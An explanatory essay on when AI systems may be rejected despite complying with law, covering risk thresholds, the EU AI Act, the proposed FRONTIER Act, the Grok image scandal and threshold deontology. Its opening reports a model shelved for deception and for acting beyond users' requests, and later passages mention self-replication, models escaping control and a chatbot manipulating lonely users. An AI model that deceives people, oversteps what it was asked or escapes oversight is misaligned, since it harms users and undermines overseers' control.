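# Thresholds for Rejecting AI Systems Regardless of Legal Compliance

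## What it means to reject a lawful AI system

Rejecting a lawful AI system means deciding that it must not be released, or must not stay in use, even though it breaks no law. This already happens with other products. A hospital may turn down a drug that regulators have approved, and an airline may ground an aircraft that is still certified. The question has become pressing for AI because the most capable systems are new, a few companies decide when to release them, and the law in many places mostly imposes duties to test, document and report.

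On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's own standard. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI viewed as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions.

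### The basic terms

Legal compliance means meeting every legal duty that applies to a system in the place where it is used. A restaurant that is licensed and passes its hygiene inspection complies with food law, even if a customer with an unusual allergy falls ill despite every precaution the law requires. The same restaurant might fail an inspection in another country.

Rejecting a lawful AI system does not require showing that its developer broke a rule. In the same way, a parent can reject a legal toy by returning it to the shop because it sheds small parts.

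The settled definition of risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it is. It appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, and in almost the same words in the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A wet kitchen floor is fairly likely to cause a bruise, while a worn lift cable has a low probability of killing several people. A single number does not fully capture both probability and severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.001 expected deaths, yet many people would accept the first and refuse the second. Anyone who sets a limit on risk therefore has to decide whether it applies only to the average or also to the worst case.

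The definition of harm is less settled. ISO/IEC defines it as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers those things and adds the infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring program that screens out older applicants causes no harm under the ISO/IEC definition, but may well do so under the AI Act's broader one.

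Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A driver with a seat belt and an airbag can still die in a crash. ISO/IEC Guide 51 points out that every product keeps some residual risk, so residual risk alone cannot be a ground for rejection, or there would be grounds to reject every product. Because the public tends to hear "safe" as "free of all hazards", the guide advises standards writers to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Measurement can establish how large a risk is, but deciding whether it is too large also requires a judgement about values.

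A threshold is a limit set in advance that changes what may be done once it is crossed. Many schools, for example, send home any child with a temperature above 38°C. The school picks the number before any child is ill, so a parent with an important meeting that morning cannot bargain over it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly argues that setting limits beforehand may prevent motivated reasoning by companies about how much risk is acceptable. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time.) A company that first asks how much danger is too much after spending a fortune on training a model is badly placed to answer honestly.

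### Forms of rejection, and who can carry them out

Not releasing a system is the earliest form of rejection, and only the developer can freely choose it. But an unreleased model can still run inside the company, where staff may use it to write code or do research. Jain touched on this in a statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users.

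Developers can also restrict access to a few users, which amounts to rejecting the system for everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, citing its large increase in capabilities. Less than three months later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In September Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was again limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

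This episode shows that rejection need not be permanent, since better safeguards can remove the reason for it. It also shows that companies usually accept or reject a model together with its safeguards and users, so the same abilities can be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another.

Withdrawal happens after a system has been released. The EU's AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal", which means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from "recall", which means getting it back from the organisations that use it or disabling it there. In ordinary speech, "withdrawal" covers both. How hard it is depends on how the developer distributed the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after launch. Not every interruption is a rejection, since services go down for many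 reasons. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot cut off access this way because copies are on other people's machines.

Buyers have the simpler power to decline a system. A school district can refuse a tutoring program, or a hospital can refuse a diagnostic tool, without having to prove anything. Their refusal binds no one else, though a very large buyer, such as a national health service, can decide whether a product survives in the market.

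The most sweeping form of rejection is a ban, which usually requires a legislature. Once a system is banned, anyone who sells it is breaking the law, so the question is no longer whether to reject a lawful system. Some of today's prohibitions began as moral objections to things that were legal at the time.

Regulators can sometimes act against a lawful AI system without waiting for a ban. The AI Act has a provision headed "Compliant AI systems which present a risk" (European Commission, *Article 82*, text as of July 2026). It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many of those used in hiring, education and policing. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk. The European Commission then decides whether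 the national measure was justified. The article requires correction first and does not mention a ban, but if only withdrawing the system would remove the risk, the order presumably has the same effect as a ban. The lawmakers therefore did not assume that following their rules makes a system acceptable.

The remaining parties who can act are courts and users. A court normally waits for somebody to bring a case, and by then the harm has often happened. A user can stop using the system, which protects that user but not people on whom others use it, such as a loan applicant whose bank scores applications by machine. Such people may not know that the system is being used on them.

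### Three ways to state a threshold

Three different kinds of rule could address the danger of biological weapons, and each needs different evidence. The first would forbid an AI system from ever giving anyone detailed, usable help in making such a weapon. The second would forbid releasing a system if doing so would raise the probability of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. The third would require special measures once a model can guide an untrained person through the difficult steps.

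The first rule prohibits a kind of act. When such a prohibition allows no exception for benefits or low probability, it is an absolute limit, often called a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on an OECD-hosted blog, separates prohibited uses, which bind people, from prohibited behaviours, which developers must design out of the system. Examples are mass surveillance of public spaces for the former and helping with a biological weapon, even when a user insists, for the latter. The essay treats self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval, as fairly easy to define. It treats "power-seeking" as hard to define, since a system that seeks faster access to information to finish a harmless task is also, in a sense, gaining power.

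The second rule is based on an amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which a system may not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a set amount of economic damage, with both numbers left to be filled in. They call this a risk threshold, though "harm-based threshold" is plainer. It limits what people care about, but somebody has to estimate the probability, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates for AI still highly unreliable.

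The third rule is based on the model's level of ability. OpenAI's policy for its most dangerous models has a level called "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the model GPT-6 Astra, explained that a model reaches this level if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended targets and without step-by-step human direction. Testers can check for such an ability before release, which is one reason companies favour capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found these to be the most common type in companies' safety frameworks. However, ability is only a stand-in for risk. The amount of computation used in training is a cruder one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training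 took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while Koessler and colleagues would use computation only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A system can cross one of the three kinds of threshold without crossing the others. A program that ranks citizens by their social behaviour may cross a threshold on acts even if it is technically simple. A very capable model with strong safeguards crosses a capability threshold but may harm no one. A mediocre chatbot with an enormous audience can do a great deal of damage without any forbidden use or alarming ability.

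### Safeguards first, or rejection

Crossing a threshold often does not lead to rejection. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the Critical capability level can still be released. GPT-6 Astra reached that level, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger protections against misuse, stricter isolation during development and wider monitoring. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

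The clearest statement of both steps is in the promises AI companies made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to apply mitigations that keep risks below them. If a system meets or exceeds a threshold, they are to proceed only if they judge that the residual risk would stay below it. If no mitigation can do that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sixteen companies had signed when the UK government announced the pledge.

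A threshold for safeguards therefore applies to the system before protections are added, and a threshold for rejection applies to the risk that remains afterwards. ISO/IEC's general procedure for products follows the same order. Designers identify the users, the likely uses and misuses, and the hazards, then estimate the risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. Rejection ends this process when further reduction fails or costs more than anyone will pay. Engineers have worked for decades on how much a company must spend to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" before it may stop.

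### An assistant with 20 million users

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. A company offers a general-purpose AI assistant that answers questions about health, money, homework and household repairs for 20 million users. The company has done all the testing, documentation, labelling and reporting that the law requires wherever it operates. Still, users occasionally come to serious harm after following its answers. One user doubles a dose of medicine. Another mixes two cleaning products in a closed bathroom. A third, in despair, gets agreement from the assistant when he needed help. "Serious harm" here means death or serious harm to health, which is roughly how the AI Act defines it for people.

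The expected number of injuries in a year is 20,000,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the assistant causes a given user such an injury in that year. Nobody knows the exact value of *p*.

| Yearly probability per user | Expected serious injuries per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 |

Even in the bottom row, the risk to an individual user is small, lower than many risks people accept without thinking. But two hundred people a year is still a lot. A product could easily pass a limit on the risk to each user and fail a limit on the total, and only the second limit becomes stricter as the product gains users.

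The table's injury count also omits facts that affect whether 20 injuries a year is a scandal or a good record. Some of the injured would have found the same bad advice elsewhere. Other users are alive because the assistant told them that their chest pain needed an ambulance. The company could make the assistant refuse every medical question, but that would prevent some rescues as well as some injuries.

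This assistant crosses no red line, because nobody built it for a forbidden purpose and it performs no forbidden act. It does not meet a capability threshold either, since its abilities are ordinary. Any case for rejecting it therefore depends on the amount of harm.

Someone who wants to make that case has to settle what rate or total of injuries is too many, and whether the good the assistant does offsets them. They also have to settle who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce the evidence or lose the decision. With a few dozen scattered cases among 20 million people, and doubt about the cause of each, both sides may be unable to establish the true rate, and the result will then depend on who bears that burden. Finally, they have to settle who may decide. The company knows most about the assistant but earns money from it, a regulator has authority but sees less, and the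 users bear the risk, though most of them have not heard of the injuries.

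## Whether obeying the law settles that a system is acceptable

The company behind the assistant with 20 million users met all its legal duties, but none of them limited how many people the assistant could injure. Whether compliance is enough to show that the assistant is acceptable depends partly on what kind of duty the law imposes.

A procedural rule requires someone to carry out a process, such as testing a system or publishing a report, without limiting the result. A substantive limit restricts the result or the use itself. For example, a law requiring a restaurant to record its fridge temperature every morning is procedural, while a law requiring the fridge to stay below 5°C sets a substantive limit. An owner who records 11°C every morning follows the procedural rule but breaks the substantive limit.

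Many American rules on AI are documentation requirements. According to the National Law Review, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use software to screen job candidates to have it audited yearly for racial and sex bias, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no audit score at which an employer must stop using the software. An employer with terrible audit results may well lose a discrimination case under another statute, but it complies with Local Law 144 once it has published the results and notified the candidates.

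### Bans and judgements in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet. A company that sells schools a camera system for reading pupils' moods cannot make it legal by testing it more thoroughly. The bans do have conditions. For instance, the ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety reasons, and the ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. Lawyers will still argue over whether the facts of a case meet these conditions, but the statute defines what is banned.

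Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. It requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to identify risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose beforehand, provided that the thresholds suit the system's purpose.

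Suppose a hiring program wrongly screens out 3% of qualified applicants under 50 and 5% of those over 50. One provider might find that gap unacceptable and withhold the program, while another might sell it on the grounds that human recruiters do worse. Article 9 does not settle which provider is right, although discrimination law might. Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice. For now, the provider usually certifies its own system, so the company judging the risk also has an interest in selling the product.

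### "As far as possible" or within reason

In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, Article 9 would have required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this seemingly strict standard was unworkable and would make AI less trustworthy.

Their evidence came from medical device regulation. The Commission had taken the phrase "as far as possible" from the EU's device rules, which require manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal left out the condition about that balance. The Commission had already pressed for a strict reading in 2010, when it objected to an international standard that let device makers weigh the cost of further precautions, much as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") does. European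 guidance then ruled out economic considerations altogether. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document.

A developer can always add another safeguard but has to stop somewhere, and a rule that forbids it to give its real reason for stopping encourages it to hide that reason. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected that in practice companies would stop at the "state of the art", which for medical devices seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. The largest companies would then set the standard for everyone else. In January 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino allowed that Google might have been too cautious before,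 but they objected to a commercial rivalry deciding the matter.

They preferred a test of reasonableness, taken from the law of negligence. A court asks how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would save many lives, but no country has one because people also need to get places. If a provider has done everything technically possible and the remaining danger is still too great for the benefit, it is reasonable to reject the system, even though it would pass a test of "as far as possible" alone.

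The difficulty is that engineers would be making value judgements before anyone has used the system, while working for an employer that profits from a lenient answer. To address this, Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the rules to give safety more weight than cost, and wanted regulators and affected groups to help decide what counts as acceptable. That would help only partly, because even if guidance lists what a provider must weigh, someone at the company still does the weighing.

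The final Act took the words "as far as technically feasible" from the European Parliament's version but dropped Parliament's requirement that risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. It also kept a limit proposed by the Council, which represents the member states' governments, that Article 9 covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this limit excludes risks that nobody can reduce, which are the ones most likely to justify rejection. A national authority could still act on them under Article 82, which covers compliant systems that endanger people, but only after evaluating the particular system.

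### Companies that write their own criteria

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but again the Act sets no acceptable level of risk. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how providers can show they comply.

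Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to write their own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, a signatory defines tiers of risk. It has to define them mainly by the model's capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. It then explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed something or the model improves after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

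The Code contains a rule for stopping, but each company decides where it applies. One signatory might draw its line at a model that gives a biology graduate meaningful help with a weapon, while another might draw it at a model that can guide a complete novice from start to finish. The first company would reject a model that the second would release, and they could both be following the Code. The Commission's AI Office can challenge criteria it finds inappropriate, but the Code alone doesn't determine whether a given model is acceptable.

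Writing it this way is reasonable because in 2025 nobody knew how to state a good numerical limit for these risks, and a bad number in a statute is hard to remove. But an outsider doesn't learn much from "complies with the Code" until they have read the company's criteria.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal, H.R. 9925, also relies on companies' own frameworks, but with more outside checking. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

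As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have to explain how the company identifies its risk thresholds and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. An independent auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. The company could loosen the framework if it published a justification within 30 days and met any minimum requirements the Department of Commerce had set.

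The bill also requires a licensed outside organisation to assess the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, at least every six months. The organisation must assess whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this standard the benchmark for the assessments. It is more demanding than checking whether a company followed its own plan, because the plan itself may be bad.

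The bill is less clear about what happens when a company fails the test. The assessor recommends corrections, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaching any of a list of duties, which includes hiring an assessor, giving it access and filing the reports. The list does not include reaching an acceptable level of risk. The Commerce Department's regulations would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might partly address this omission. There is also an emergency power to suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. As the bill stands, an assessor could therefore find that a model's dangers outweigh its benefits, and the company could report this on time and keep selling the model.

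The bill's definition of catastrophe also excludes many serious harms. It requires a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, a model committing an act such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping control. An assistant that seriously injures two hundred people a year in separate incidents at home would not meet this definition.

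### The argument that compliance is not enough

The usual argument has these premises:

1. A company can carry out a required process properly and still end up with a dangerous system.
2. Developers build new kinds of system faster than lawmakers write rules for them.
3. Some serious wrongs break no law.

If even one of these premises is true of a system, its compliance does not show that it is acceptable. Some of the premises are stronger than others, though.

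The claim about process is clearly true of rules like Local Law 144 and largely true of the FRONTIER Act. Article 9 is a harder case because it requires an acceptable outcome. A provider that honestly judged its risk unacceptable and sold the system anyway would break the law. The premise holds there only because the provider makes the judgement, and may make it badly or too generously. Procedures also change outcomes more than the argument implies. A company that has to test for a danger may find it, and once it has recorded the danger, it will have trouble claiming in court that it did not know.

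Liability law also fills some of the gap. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. That gives companies a reason to care about outcomes as well as paperwork. But compensation comes after the injury, and a company that can afford to pay may keep selling the product.

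The delay affects broad rules much less than detailed ones. Negligence law did not need an amendment for each new machine. The AI Act also requires the Commission to review its list of bans every year. Detailed technical criteria go out of date faster. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a dangerous model could one day be trained with half the computation the bill specifies, it would escape the duties tied to that threshold until Congress passed another law.

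The premise about wrongs that break no law needs the most care, because a legislature may be silent for different reasons. Lawmakers may not have thought of the problem, may have considered it and decided to leave people free, or may have tried to act and failed. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI that the governor vetoed in March 2025 over concerns about innovation, and a Connecticut bill passed the state senate but stalled in the house, according to the National Law Review. It would be odd to read either result as a finding by the people of that state that the systems were safe.

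A companion chatbot might tell lonely users that their friends do not really care about them, because users without friends spend more time chatting. Some places may have a law that covers this, but the chatbot harms its users even where no law does, and its maker should recognize that without a statute. The premise that a lawful AI system can still be unacceptable seems sound for wrongs that lawmakers overlooked. It gives much less support to someone whose objection lawmakers considered and rejected.

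### The case for letting the law decide

Even informed, well-meaning people disagree deeply about AI. Some think a chatbot for the bereaved is a comfort and others think it is a fraud, but they all have to live under the same rules. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that legislation deserves respect because it lets people who disagree about justice settle on a common course, with each person's view counting equally. Voting cannot settle disagreements if the losing side can treat every vote as advisory and impose its own threshold by other means.

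Predictability also matters. A small company may spend two years building a tutoring program to meet the published rules. If the firm that rents it servers then refuses to host the program because of an unwritten moral standard, the company could not have prepared for the refusal and has nowhere to appeal. Obernolte said that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance, and a developer who follows those rules might reasonably expect other companies not to block its product.

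Private vetoes also lack accountability. Voters can remove a legislator and a court can overturn a regulator's decision, but nobody can vote out the head of a cloud company, and only a handful of companies run the infrastructure on which most AI systems depend. When one of them blocks a system, it may have excellent reasons or it may be protecting a rival product of its own, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which. People who approve of the block because they dislike the system might object if a company whose values they detest had the same power.

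This is a strong case, but it assumes that the law has decided which systems are acceptable. Article 9 and the Code of Practice mostly require companies to make that decision themselves, and the FRONTIER Act would do much the same for companies below the largest tier. A provider that judges its own system unacceptable under Article 9 is doing what the legislature asked. Congress had set no standard when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company was not overruling lawmakers.

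The worry about accountability also applies when a company decides to release a system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a Commission paper from 2000 that called choosing an acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility". If that is right, a company has no more mandate to accept a risk on everyone's behalf than to refuse it.

The case for deferring to law is strongest where lawmakers have considered the specific question and answered it. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would exclude risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form. If it passed, a cloud company that cut off a model for repeating textbook chemistry would be substituting its own view for one that Congress had deliberately adopted. The case also depends on who is rejecting the system and how much power they have over others. A buyer that declines a product is not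 overriding the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to set their own rules for the AI that their governments buy.

### Hard and soft ethics

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, offered a way to sort these cases in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). Hard ethics, in his terms, concerns what the law ought to be, as when people campaign for a new ban or oppose a law they consider unjust. Soft ethics concerns what a person or company should do, or refrain from doing, beyond what existing law requires, without trying to change the law or get around it.

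A developer that withholds a lawful model because the model deceives people is practising soft ethics, as is a school that turns down a lawful tutoring program. Neither treats the law as mistaken, because the law permits them to refuse. Someone who thinks nobody should be allowed to sell the program is making a claim in hard ethics and ought to take it to a legislature. This distinction answers much of the objection about private vetoes, because refusing something oneself needs less justification than preventing everyone else from having it, though the difference shrinks as the refuser gets bigger.

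Floridi thought that soft ethics, which means doing more than the law requires, works only where the law is already broadly right, and he had the EU in mind. Where a law requires something wrong, such as handing a list of dissidents to the police, doing a little more than it requires doesn't help. A company's own standards can also serve as an excuse for having no law. If an industry persuades a legislature not to act by promising to go beyond compliance, the public loses an enforceable limit.

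### Sexualised images made with Grok

Outrage over an AI system recently led to legislation. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines soon after. All three restored access within weeks, after the companies gave assurances about safeguards.

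Grok was not a simple example of a lawful system that people found repugnant, because a good many laws already applied:

- In Britain, making sexual images of children was a long-standing crime, even if the images were fake. Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent had been an offence since January 2024. Parliament had also made it an offence to create one, but the government did not bring that offence into force until February 2026.
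- In the EU, the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content spreading on its network, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on January 26. A 2024 directive obliges member states to criminalise making and publicly sharing such images, but gives them until June 2027.
- In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 had made it a crime to publish such images. Platforms did not have to run a system for removing them on request until May 2026.

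Most of these laws applied to the person who made or shared a picture, or to the platform that spread it. Neither the AI Act's eight original bans nor the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act covered the tool itself. The Parliament and the Council added a ninth ban in 2026, and it took effect on December 2, about eleven months after the scandal began. That is fast for legislation, but the ban did not help the women whose pictures were already online.

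*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the new ban on systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people report. An organisation that uses the system is liable only if it uses it to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

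An app that exists to undress people is therefore illegal however well it is run. A general image generator is legal if its filters work reliably, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them, but illegal if anyone can get the same result by typing a sentence. In 2025 the National Law Review described the Article 5 bans as applying regardless of safeguards, but for general-purpose tools this ban depends on them. The provider first judges how reliable its filters must be, as it does under Article 9, but a regulator who disagrees can now treat the system as banned.

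## Absolute limits and limits on the level of risk

The EU's new ban on AI-made sexual images contains two kinds of rule. Apps built to undress people are subject to an absolute limit, which no benefit or low probability of harm can override. For general image generators, the ban limits the level of risk, so it tolerates some failures but leaves open how many.

Hospitals use both absolute limits and limits on the level of risk. A surgeon may never operate drunk, even on an easy case that would probably go well. But a surgical ward will always have some infections, so managers step in when the rate passes a set figure.

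An absolute limit depends on the claims that no amount of good could justify the act and that a small chance of harm does not excuse it. Serious critics object to the first claim because obeying a prohibition may sometimes bring about a catastrophe, and to the second because almost everything people do carries some chance of hurting someone.

### When enough is at stake

Consequentialists judge a choice by its results. Before releasing an AI system, they would compare the good and harm they expect from releasing it with what they expect from holding it back. This reasoning suits limits on the level of risk but does not naturally lead to absolute limits, because any act could be right if enough good came of it.

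The usual objection to consequentialism is a case called Transplant, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Five people will die unless they receive new organs, and their surgeon could save them all by taking the organs of a healthy patient. If nothing else is affected, a consequentialist seems to have to approve of killing the healthy patient, which most people find monstrous.

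Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they produce, and many of them explain this through rights. On this view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, because the patient has a right to his own body. Someone who thinks this way might reject an AI system that scores citizens on their loyalty and denies train tickets to the worst scorers, even if crime fell as a result, because the people denied tickets would still be wronged.

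Some consequentialists accept firm prohibitions because they expect that officials who are allowed to break a rule whenever it seems useful will misjudge when to do so. They think a rule without exceptions will work out better over time. Critics reply that it makes no sense to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. That reply is weaker for AI companies and governments than for an imaginary surgeon with perfect information, because companies and governments rarely know that an exception would do more good and often benefit from believing that it would.

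Strict deontologists face the opposite difficulty. Suppose a million people will die unless a hidden nuclear device is found, and only torturing an innocent person will reveal where it is. An absolutist says torture is still wrong. Threshold deontologists say the prohibition holds against ordinary benefits but no longer applies once enough is at stake. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls such a prohibition a threshold constraint. Crossing a safety threshold usually has the reverse effect, bringing a prohibition into force.

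In the simple version, one fixed level of disaster overrides every prohibition, whereas the sliding-scale version raises that level with the seriousness of the wrong. On the sliding scale, reading a stranger's messages might be permissible to save ten lives, while torturing him might be permissible only to save many thousands, if at all.

### Whether the switching point is arbitrary

If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, it is hard to see why saving nine hundred does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main difficulty for threshold deontology, and it describes a strange consequence that the legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. The rule forbids killing one innocent person to save them. But if a rescuer put one more person in danger, the threshold would be met, and the rescuer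 could kill the innocent person to save all thousand. Putting an extra person at risk should not make the killing acceptable.

It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold has been passed. If every further decision depends only on the consequences, the prohibition no longer has any effect. If the prohibition still counts but can be outweighed, threshold deontology begins to look like consequentialism with a heavy penalty for certain acts.

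In a thesis defending the view, Cook argues that we can find the thresholds through a kind of democratic appeal to common moral intuitions. This would at least stop one official from picking a convenient number. But people may give different answers when the same case is worded differently, and a majority can be wrong about what it may do to a minority.

Another reply comes from the debate about which beings have moral status, where any minimum level of a trait such as sentience attracts the same complaint. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the common answer that such thresholds are merely vague, and argues that crossing one changes a being's status moderately rather than radically. Applied to prohibitions, this would mean that the thousandth life matters only a little more than the 999th, so the threshold's exact location would be less important. But it would also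 bring the theory closer to ordinary weighing, and so partly concede another objection.

The objection seems less serious for people who write rules. Nobody can prove that the voting age should be 18 rather than 17 and a half, but there are good reasons not to set it at five. A legislature can choose any number within a reasonable range as long as it does so beforehand and applies the number to everyone. The incentives in Alexander's example are more worrying. If a government may use a forbidden surveillance system whenever a thousand lives are at stake, its security services have a reason to conclude that a threat is that large.

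### Rights against a small chance of harm

Everyone knows what will happen in those examples, but with AI, people usually know only that something might happen. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. If any probability would, nobody may drive, run a power station or publish a recipe containing nuts. Each car trip, for example, exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death, and the driver cannot get consent from all of them.

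A natural repair is to set a cutoff below which a chance of harm violates no right. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against this idea in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In a version of their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill people below, and only shooting them will stop it. Each skier is probably a murderer, but there is a 4% chance that he is innocent and doesn't know what he is doing. If the cutoff is 5%, the rule permits shooting either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

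The assistant with 20 million users raises the same problem on a larger scale. If the yearly chance of serious injury is one in a million for each user, most people would call that negligible. The chance that it seriously injures at least one of them, if the injuries are independent, is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^20,000,000 ≈ 0.999999998.

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that a right belongs to a particular person, so the risks that different people face should not be added together. On their view, a regulator protecting rights would limit the risk to each user and would need a different reason to limit the total risk.

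The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a different solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He presumed that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, and argued that a fair exchange could override this right. A driver endangers other people, but they may drive too and endanger the driver, and all of them are better off than they would be without cars. The exchange need not involve the same risk on both sides, since someone who never drives still benefits from food that arrives by lorry. Hansson concluded that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

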